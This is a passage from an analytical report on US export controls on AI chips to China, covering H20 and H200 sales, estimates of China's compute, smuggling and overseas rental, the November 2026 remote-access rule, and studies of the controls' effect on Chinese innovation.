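TPP leaves out memory speed, which strongly affects how fast a chip can run a finished model. To write each word of an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. An H100 reads about 3,300 gigabytes a second, so with a 66-gigabyte model it needs 20 milliseconds per word. An H20 reads 4,000 and needs 16.5, so it is faster for a single user even though it calculates more slowly. With many users at once, each reading of the parameters serves all of them and calculating speed matters more, but ChinaTalk still considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for running finished models.

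Chinese firms bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US government stopped the sales in April 2025. Together, these chips have the computing speed of about 224,000 H100s and the memory bandwidth of about 1.8 million. The government stopped the sales by writing to Nvidia to require a licence for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. It left the limits on total processing performance (TPP) unchanged.

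The halt in H20 sales to China lasted about three months. In July, after Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied President Trump, the company said it would get its licences (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended that month, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. By the time BIS approved sales in August, Chinese officials were discouraging firms from buying the chip, and China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over supposed security risks in it.

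Washington began the pause, and Beijing did much to prolong it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, the pause helped Huawei overtake Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed.

### The H200 and Beijing's own limits

The H200, which President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell to China, has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20. It uses the same processor as the H100 but has more and faster memory. The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS now therefore limits memory speed directly. The H200 is below both limits, while Nvidia's later B200, with a TPP of 36,000 and a memory speed of 8,000 gigabytes a second, exceeds both and still faces a presumption of denial.

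By May 2026 the United States had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But very few of the chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong by mid-July (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

Beijing was now stricter than Washington. That month Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted firms to favour Chinese chips for running models. In August James reported that most of each firm's US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. China in effect had a narrow import control, based on buyer, quantity and use. It got some of the best available chips for work that Chinese chips do badly, and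 kept the rest of the market for Huawei and its Chinese competitors.

### What had arrived by December 2026

ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips in the summer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By early November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and small quantities had entered China through intermediaries. About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

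| Stage | AI chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to sell | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved | More than 879,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong | About 600,000 H200s |
| Beijing might approve (reported in July) | Fewer than 200,000 H200s |
| Reached large internet companies on the mainland | About 10,000 H200s each |

US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so an Nvidia H200 chip in a Hong Kong warehouse already counts as exported to China, although no mainland firm can use it yet.

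The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. At $25,000 to $40,000 each, that would be only 60,000 to 96,000 chips. Nvidia may have recorded many of the sales elsewhere or in another quarter, or the two people who gave Reuters the figure may have been wrong.

Both accounts are compatible with deliveries of tens of thousands of chips to the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips and left them out of its sales forecast without giving a reason. Any large increase would therefore probably have to come from the Hong Kong stockpile.

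Chinese firms wanted more Nvidia chips than they could get. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times as much as a year earlier. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that the three companies had also ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, a workstation card weak enough to comply with the US rules. Chinese orders for the card exceeded 6 million in all. Nvidia reportedly told partners that they might get 5 to 10 percent of what they had asked for, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* cites a later report of about 1 percent. Nvidia's limited production restricts these sales much more than any export rule does.

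### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms could use about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. The count leaves out the H200s, since it predates their delivery.

| Source | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
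| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide. On that basis, ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's computing power at about an eighth, though dividing China's total by the worldwide figure gives 14 percent, or about a seventh. Given the full range for China's total, the share could be anywhere from 9 to 24 percent.

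The estimate for legal imports is the most reliable because the sellers publish accounts. The rental estimate, the least reliable, comes from a simulation that picks a random size for each known overseas data centre from a plausible range, then adds an allowance for undiscovered ones. The smuggling estimate uses a similar method, and rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100 equivalents for 2025 after news of a single alleged scheme. Epoch AI's median for smuggling through 2025 is higher, at 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI notes that each median lies within the other's range, but with ranges this wide, that is only weak evidence that the estimates agree.

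The label "Chinese chips" also overstates how much China made itself. Huawei's 910B and 910C account for about 700,000 of the 904,000. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 of the 910B, which has one processor die, and 650,000 of the 910C, which has two, for a total of 1.9 million dies. Huawei had obtained more than that from TSMC, so TSMC could in principle have made all of them. It is unclear how many SMIC made instead, but a large part of this "domestic" computing power came from TSMC dies that Huawei obtained despite the controls.

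Rated speed probably also overstates how well Huawei's chips perform. The 910C is rated at about three-quarters of the speed of an H100, but it reached only about 60 percent in DeepSeek's tests, according to Blablová and Rahman. They add that developers find Huawei's software unstable and poorly documented.

Distance is a weak reason to doubt that Chinese firms can use rented chips overseas for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts it because data takes too long to travel between China and the data centres. That delay would badly slow a run split between distant sites, but a firm in Beijing could do the whole run inside one data centre in Malaysia and would only need to send the data and collect the result. Chinese rules against sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle, as a reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed out.

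A second ChinaTalk writer independently estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. This agreement gives the figure some support, although ChinaTalk claims only that it is accurate to within a factor of ten. The chips physically in China can also be checked against customs data. Excluding rented chips, ChinaTalk's total is 1.8 million, or 9 percent of the world's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 10 percent of AI computing power has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. The two organizations' estimates are not fully independent, since ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI.

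In one forecast, China would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. The B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as the older H100, so this is roughly 800,000 H100 equivalents. Legally imported H200s would make up about 60 percent, or 480,000 chips, and Huawei's domestic production about 25 percent, or 200,000 H100 equivalents. Smuggled chips and Huawei chips made abroad would supply the rest.

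By December mainland China had received perhaps a tenth as many H200s as forecast, while Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output for the year at 880,000 H100 equivalents. The total may well be close to the forecast, even though the forecasts for its two main parts were far off. The forecast was also fairly accurate about how many H200s American officials would allow and Nvidia could ship, if the Hong Kong figure is right, but it was wrong about how many Beijing would let in.

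### Horinger and the largest American site

National totals don't show how much computing power a developer can use in one place, which matters for the largest training runs. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds an estimated 81,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. This is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

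Epoch AI worked out Horinger's capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment, company statements and the efficiency of Huawei's chips. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building opened in June 2025 with computing power equivalent to 19,000 H100s. Two more had opened by August 2026.

The world's largest site in August 2024 was Google's, with about 80,000 H100 equivalents, so Horinger was two years behind by this measure. The capacity of the largest site has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, which expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028. If both trends continue, Horinger will then have about 3 percent of the largest site's capacity.

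The building due to open there in early 2028 should have room for 100,000 of Huawei's newer chips, but Epoch AI expects it to add only about 37,000 H100 equivalents, partly because Epoch assumes that a quarter of the space will stay empty. Huawei's 910C also does only about half as many calculations per unit of energy as Nvidia's B200. China can build more power stations to make up for this, but the shortage of chips is harder to overcome.

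China is also trying to link its smaller sites. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article from the data-centre contractor Introl, claims that a network opened in December 2025 connects 40 cities and works at 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre. That figure seems doubtful for large training runs, and even if it is right, the network adds no chips.

The comparison with Horinger somewhat understates China's access to computing power. China overall has about 14 percent as much AI computing power as the United States, which is twice the ratio between the two sites, and Chinese firms rent some large clusters abroad.

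### How much of the gap the controls explain

Much of the gap in computing power comes from lower Chinese investment. American companies were investing 4 to 5 times as much as Chinese ones, according to a rough figure in a forum discussion, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*. If each dollar had bought as much computing power in China as in the United States, China would have had 14 to 18 units for every 72 in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that it has 10. On this arithmetic, Chinese firms got 30 to 45 percent less computing power than their money would otherwise have bought, but they would still have been far behind with no controls at all.

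This probably understates the effect of the controls because it takes Chinese spending as given, when the controls also limit spending by blocking chip sales. The threefold rise in server prices and the $35 billion of orders for a workstation card suggest that Chinese firms would have spent more. The orders exaggerate demand, though, because buyers who expect to receive a tenth of what they order have good reason to order ten times what they need. Chinese AI companies also have less to spend. Epoch AI found that the six leading ones earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

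Today's gap in computing power depends mostly on what Chinese firms could buy in 2025 and 2026, because the market is growing so fast. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold was sold in the past year. The A800s and H800s that went to China under the 2022 rule are now about 5 percent of ChinaTalk's total, though allowing those sales once looked like a serious failure.

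In those two years Beijing also kept chips out. The 600,000 H200s reported to be in Hong Kong would increase the computing power inside China by a third, and Beijing could admit them without anyone else's permission. The American controls are therefore not directly responsible for their absence. But Beijing might have worried less about depending on Nvidia if Washington had not already cut off the A100, the H800 and, for a time, the H20.

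The controls on equipment also make the limits on chip sales matter more. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that opposes selling China better chips, argues that Huawei can't meet demand even at home because the equipment controls keep it from producing at scale. If it is right, a Chinese firm that can't buy an Nvidia chip usually goes without, and an estimate based only on the sales limits would attribute to them an effect that both sets of controls produce together.

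For an upper estimate, McGuire calculated that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. It would also have more than doubled ChinaTalk's total. But at $25,000 each, the chips would have cost $75 billion, excluding buildings and power. That is slightly more than the $70 billion Introl gives for coming Chinese investment in the field. Nvidia would also have needed to find the factory capacity and memory, probably leaving less for other customers. Without any controls, China might have had up to twice the computing power it has now, but the United States would still have had several times as much as China.

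## Smuggling and rented computing

Chinese firms get just over half of their computing power from smuggled or rented chips, by ChinaTalk's count. These are the two ways around a chip control. Smuggling, which was always illegal, moves the chip to a forbidden user, usually through a buyer in another country who hides where it is going. With renting, which was mostly legal until November 2026, the chip stays where it is and the forbidden user pays to use its computing power over the internet.

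### Estimating the smuggled volume

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China through 2025. The first starts with about 282,000 H100 equivalents that, according to indictments and news reports, reached smugglers or went missing after a legitimate supplier sold them. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The second method multiplies the number of Chinese sellers of banned chips by the amount each one sells. Reporters have found dozens of these sellers, since selling the chips is not illegal in China.

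| Method | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted or missing chips | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Chinese sellers | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that has been detected. Epoch AI's central guess is about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Suppose that 130,000 H100 equivalents from the known cases reached China. The total would be 520,000 if those cases are a quarter of all smuggling, 1.3 million if they are a tenth, and about 160,000 if they are 80 percent.

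The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI estimated 169,000. The two estimates are close but not fully independent, because Epoch AI borrowed part of its model from CNAS. ChinaTalk also based its estimate on the CNAS figure. CNAS drew on 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

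Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because a smuggler has to mislead Malaysian customs but has less reason to mislead Chinese customs. At the prices in the largest US smuggling case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100 equivalents. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons too, so the gap is evidence of large-scale smuggling but not proof.

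Even when smuggling succeeds, the control raises the price. Epoch AI puts resale prices at about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, close to the premium the Soviets paid for illegal purchases.

### What prosecutors have shown

The amounts proved in court are much smaller than the estimates. A plea deal in one US case against the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, about 0.3 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate.

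In the largest case, which is still unproven, US prosecutors accuse people linked to the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. Prosecutors allege in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and Epoch AI infers from other passages that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth reached China overall.

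The Department of Justice (2026) counts 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the second Trump administration. They include four men arrested in November 2025 over shipments that allegedly went through Malaysia and Thailand (Gerut, 2025, *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*). Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers worth more than $390 million (Chambers, *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers*).

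Researchers who rely on documents find only small amounts. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that studies trade and company records, identified 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. These are minimum figures, since smugglers try not to leave records, but most of the estimated 660,000 rests on assumptions about smuggling that nobody has observed.

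There is no longer any dispute that smuggling happens. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia acknowledged at a recent hearing that some of the company's chips had ended up in China despite the restrictions.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company founded in Singapore in 2023, became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, containing at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips.

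The other 50,000 make up more than a third of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. Nobody has shown publicly where they went. Some could have been in storage or in transit when Nvidia counted, so Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China.

The US government has confirmed part of the story. The Department of Justice says the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Tom's Hardware reports that Singapore has confirmed its own investigation. As of 11 November 2026, no charges had been reported against Megaspeed or Nvidia (EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice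 Department Request* (2026)).

Accounts differ on why Commerce stopped its own inquiry. The New York Times reported that it stopped after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Justice Department had asked for the pause, which is normal when a criminal case takes priority. Both accounts could be true. The government's statement does not mention the lawyer. House Democrats asked Commerce for records of any contact with Nvidia by 1 December, according to EconoTimes.

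The case also shows why investigators need to know where the chips are. If the missing chips are in China, somebody broke the law, but if they were in a Malaysian data centre with Chinese customers, that was probably legal at the time.

### How renting escaped the controls

Export controls apply when a product crosses a border. A Chinese firm that rents a chip in Malaysia receives only the results of the chip's calculations, so for years this did not count as an export. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that BIS could have set conditions on remote use when it licensed chips for foreign data centres, but had not done so. BIS had even less power over data centres inside the United States, because domestic chip sales are not exports.

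Chinese firms have turned to foreign data centres and cloud companies for chips that Nvidia could not have sold them in China. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud company.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese firms rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. The lower figure comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true amount is probably close to it. The upper figure is the 20 million sold worldwide minus chips that are not for rent and those used by leading American AI developers. To reach it, Chinese firms would have to be renting practically everything on the market. ChinaTalk estimates about 1 million.

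### How much the leaks weaken the control

The table adds smuggled and rented chips to those that Chinese firms obtained legally or made domestically. It compares the totals with about 14.4 million H100 equivalents in the United States, which is 72 percent (Epoch AI's figure for the American share) of the 20 million that chip designers had sold.

| Computing power available to Chinese firms | H100 equivalents | US advantage |
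|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese chips | 1.4 million | 11 times |
| With smuggled chips | 1.8 million | 8 times |
| With smuggled and rented chips | 2.8 million | 5 times |
| With high estimates for both (1.6 million smuggled, 1.8 million rented) | 4.8 million | 3 times |

On these figures, the leaks roughly double China's computing power and halve the American advantage, so the control is much weaker but still has some effect.

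These totals may understate the damage where it matters most, in training the best models. Tan finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia. A rented cluster comes assembled, with the newest chips and technical support, while smuggled chips often arrive in small lots, and ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia won't service them. Renting was therefore probably the more serious leak, and no amount of enforcement could have stopped it before November 2026.

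### The rule of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026 an exporter has needed a licence if it knows its AI chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies to later transfers, so an owner who starts serving Chinese customers after buying the chips may need a licence too.

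According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, counted across all the chips serving such companies at one data centre or a group of linked ones. That is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. INF Tech's cluster would be at about seven times the limit, and Tencent's at 45 times. Data centres that were already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. This exception could matter a lot to ByteDance.

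The rule also requires licences for sales of AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, whatever the chips are for. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore build a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

Commerce chose the five countries because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The evidence is much stronger for some than for others. Malaysia and Singapore appear repeatedly in smuggling cases, and Thailand appears in at least one. None of the cases above involves Brazil. India is not among the five, although C4ADS found diverted shipments there.

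Malaysia can also argue that it is already helping. Under US pressure, it introduced permits for shipping American AI chips in 2025, and it intercepted servers worth $12.2 million in October 2026, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). In June 2026, its officers seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). But both seizures are tiny compared with the $3.2 billion missing from the country's trade figures.

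The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote use into line with the limits on shipping chips. Critics had already objected to such controls. Tan reports the argument that Washington can cut off rented computing only once and should save the threat for a more dangerous moment. Another objection is that cloud companies might buy Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork, although China has few to spare. A third is that American intelligence agencies may learn something from Chinese firms' use of American clouds, and would lose that information if those firms left.

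The legality of earlier rentals is also disputed. Tan described the rentals as perfectly legal, but the rule contains claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable". If BIS tries to punish companies for old contracts, courts may have to decide.

Chinese firms can apparently still rent computing inside the United States, because the rule controls exports and transfers abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let BIS control such rentals too. Without it, a Chinese firm that loses its data centre in Malaysia could try to rent one in Virginia, though the US government could monitor it more easily there.

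### Enforcement and chip location checks

BIS has to enforce all this with a small budget and staff. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal 2024, and the servers in the alleged Supermicro scheme were worth 13 times that. The bureau had fewer than 600 employees that year, and as recently as 2023 a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. Tan cites the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress and found that BIS was already short of resources for checking physical exports. The new rule also requires checks on data centre customers around the world, so cloud companies will have to do most of them.

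Large fines can make up for some of this by giving companies a reason to police themselves. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against the toolmaker Applied Materials for illegally shipping China equipment worth half that amount, according to Fortune (2026). The government also claims that penalties have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration, but it is unclear which figures it is comparing, since BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023. Fines do little to deter a front company that exists for only a few months.

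The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for checking whether they have been diverted. The Commerce Department could choose among location signals, inspections and other methods. One option is for the chip to answer a signal from a server at a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server. A signal needs about 30 milliseconds to go from Singapore to Beijing and back, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in Beijing.

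In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could track its chips. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

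The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gave Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this is too slow and that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, when only random ones would catch people who move chips before inspectors arrive. Location checks would also not prevent renting, because a rented chip stays where its owner says it is.

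The act was not yet law on 9 December 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg story, reports that the annual defence bill includes the act and that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) does not mention the act in its announcement of the bill's text. The official text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still an unnumbered bill, and neither chamber had held its final vote.

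## Does refusal make the target innovate faster?

Even a control that nobody can smuggle past could fail in the long run if the buyers it cuts off respond by inventing more. A firm that can no longer buy a part has a reason to develop one, but losing the part, and perhaps money and research partners too, makes developing anything harder. Two careful studies of Chinese firms found opposite results. In one, patent applications rose by about 40 percent after a US control, and in the other they fell by about 10 percent.

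### Importers after the 2007 rule

In June 2007 BIS began to require licences for a list of dual-use goods if the exporter knew they were for military use in China. The draft rule had covered 77 customs categories, but BIS dropped 18 after public comments and a review, leaving 59. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the dropped products as a comparison, since BIS had seriously considered controlling them too. It compared firms that had imported any of the 59 before 2007 with firms that had imported some of the 18 but none of the 59. The sample included about 10,400 firms, with data up to 2013.

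Relative to the comparison firms, the importers bought 89.5 percent less of the controlled goods from the United States and 55.4 percent less worldwide, so other countries' suppliers did not make up the loss. Their R&D spending rose by 49.1 percent, their patent applications by 41.3 percent and their number of active inventors by 30.4 percent. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods filed more than four times as many related patents as before.

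The fall in imports is probably exaggerated. By definition, the comparison firms had imported none of the controlled goods before 2007, so their imports of those goods could not fall. The other group included every firm that had bought such goods even once, and some of those firms would have stopped anyway. When Liu and colleagues compared products instead of firms, imports of the controlled products still fell, but most of the estimates were too imprecise to be statistically significant.

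The increases in patenting also look smaller as counts. By the study's figures, importers had each filed roughly 0.24 applications a year, so a 41 percent rise is about one extra application per firm every ten years. Suppliers went from about 0.02 related applications a year each to 0.09, or roughly 90 more a year across all 1,321 suppliers. The supplier figure is also weaker because Liu and colleagues identified suppliers from tax invoices, which were available only from 2014. The sample would therefore include firms that had learned to make a controlled product since 2007 but might miss those that had tried and failed.

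The study's percentages depend partly on how it handles zeros, because most firms reported no R&D and filed no patents in a typical year. The formula it uses to include these zeros gives a lot of weight to firms that go from nothing to something, and its result for R&D would change if spending were recorded in yuan instead of thousands of yuan. Liu and colleagues also tried two other methods. When they matched firms on their earlier characteristics, they found an increase in patents but no clear rise in R&D. A method that needs complete records for every year showed an increase in R&D spending but no clear rise in total patents. Patents related to the controlled goods rose under all three methods, so that finding is the most reliable.

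The rule seems to have been a fairly mild shock for most importers. Customs categories are broad, so the 59 included headphones, laptops and ball bearings as well as jet engines and precision machine tools. Civilian sales remained legal, although many American exporters avoided them because they could not tell which buyers had military ties. The importers' sales fell by only 3.4 percent.

### Firms on the Entity List

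*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), examines firms that BIS put on the Entity List. Its sample of about 28,000 Chinese firms that patented regularly, drawn from a global patent database, includes 182 listed firms. The researchers matched firms listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same industry with similar patent records. They counted only invention patents, which Chinese examiners check more thoroughly than other kinds. To adjust for quality, they weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it within three years, compared with similar patents.

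Listed firms filed 9.9 percent fewer patents than the matched firms, or 14.0 percent fewer after adjusting for quality. A method better suited to firms that BIS listed in different years put the fall in the unadjusted count at about 24 percent.

The whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors before being listed. Those firms then filed about 19 percent fewer patents, while the other listed firms filed about 56 percent more. The 56 percent figure rests on few firms, though, since the two effects average out to the overall decline only if firms with American co-inventors make up about five-sixths of the data on listed firms.

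| | 2007 rule | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| What the US restricted | 59 product categories, for military use | Most US goods, for named firms |
| Years studied | 2000–2013 | 2006–2021 |
| Patent applications | +41.3% | −9.9% |
| Patents adjusted for quality | Not measured, but granted invention patents rose | −14.0% |
| Applications outside China | Not measured | −15.7% |
| R&D spending | +49.1% | Not measured |
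| Firms with earlier US co-inventors | Not measured | −19% |
| Firms without them | Not measured | +56% |

Total patent applications barely changed at listed firms in the top tenth of their industry by accumulated patents, but fell about 15 percent at the rest. The matched sample probably leaves out the largest filers. Its listed firms averaged 31 applications a year before their listing, compared with 81 a year before 2018 for all listed firms, and their counts varied too little for the sample to include a company like Huawei, which files thousands.

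Other studies of the Entity List have mixed results. Liu, Ruan and Zheng, in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, found that patenting rose at publicly traded firms on the list. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, used data from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in R&D spending. Publicly traded companies tend to be large and can raise money more easily, so the rise in patenting may reflect the same advantage that protected the top tenth in the World Bank study.

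### Why the results differ

The type of control explains part of the difference. Under the 2007 rule, a typical importer lost access to a few products but could still buy everything else. A listing can cut a firm off from most American goods at once, and the MITRE study found that listed firms lost roughly half their revenue. A firm that loses that much revenue has less to spend on research, however much it needs the results. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the listed firms without American co-inventors also faced broad restrictions and filed more patents.

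Losing American collaborators is a better explanation. After a listing, the number of American inventors per patent fell by 0.115, when the sample average was only 0.11. Few of the importers in the 2007 study can have had such partners, since only about 12 percent of them filed any patent in a typical year before the rule. The two studies may therefore agree more than they seem to, because in both, firms that lost access to goods but had no American research partners filed more patents.

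That reading still depends on a small group of listed firms, and those with American co-inventors probably relied more on American technology in other ways. Cao and colleagues compared firms in the same industry and year to separate the effect of the list from that of the China Initiative, a US Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that began in 2018 and may have discouraged joint research. This works only if the campaign affected listed and unlisted firms equally, but it may well have frightened off the partners of listed firms more.

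The two studies also cover different periods. In 2007 most Chinese manufacturers did little research, so a small effort could produce a large percentage increase. The firms listed from 2018 were already filing many patents. The World Bank data end in 2021, too soon for slow projects to show up, but this point is fairly weak because the importers began responding to the 2007 rule within about two years.

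The Chinese government's plans are a bigger worry for the 2007 study. BIS kept the products with the clearest military uses in the rule, and those uses also gave the Chinese government a reason to want the products made at home. It published its technology plan in 2006, just before the rule. If officials favoured firms that used those products, patenting would have risen faster at those firms even without the American control. The two groups had similar trends in earlier years, but that can't rule out the effect of a policy that began at almost the same time.

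### What patents leave out

Chinese local governments paid firms to file patents for years, so a rise in applications can mean that firms were chasing subsidies. Liu and colleagues compared firms in the same county and year, which removes the effect of any payment open to every local firm. Their main count includes a lesser category of patent that gets a lighter examination, but they found that granted invention patents also rose. Subsidies would still distort the result if officials gave more to firms that had lost American supplies. Hayakawa and Yang found a similar pattern with the Entity List, where government support increased for the firms facing the strictest terms. Without that support, the listed firms might have filed even fewer patents.

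A fall in patents can also mislead. A listed firm that expects to lose its foreign customers has less reason to protect its inventions abroad, which could explain much of the 15.7 percent fall in foreign and international applications. Patents also reveal how an invention works, and a firm quietly replacing American technology may prefer to keep its methods secret. Adjusting for quality can mislead too, because the adjustment depends on citations, which could fall because foreign companies had stopped following a listed firm's work.

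The 2007 study counts patents, inventors and spending. It does not identify any breakthroughs or establish whether the firms became more productive, but it has sometimes been presented as showing more than this. Wen, one of the study's researchers, wrote with Blanding in *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (2026) that restrictions can "spur breakthroughs that sanctions aim to stop".

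### More patents, less profit

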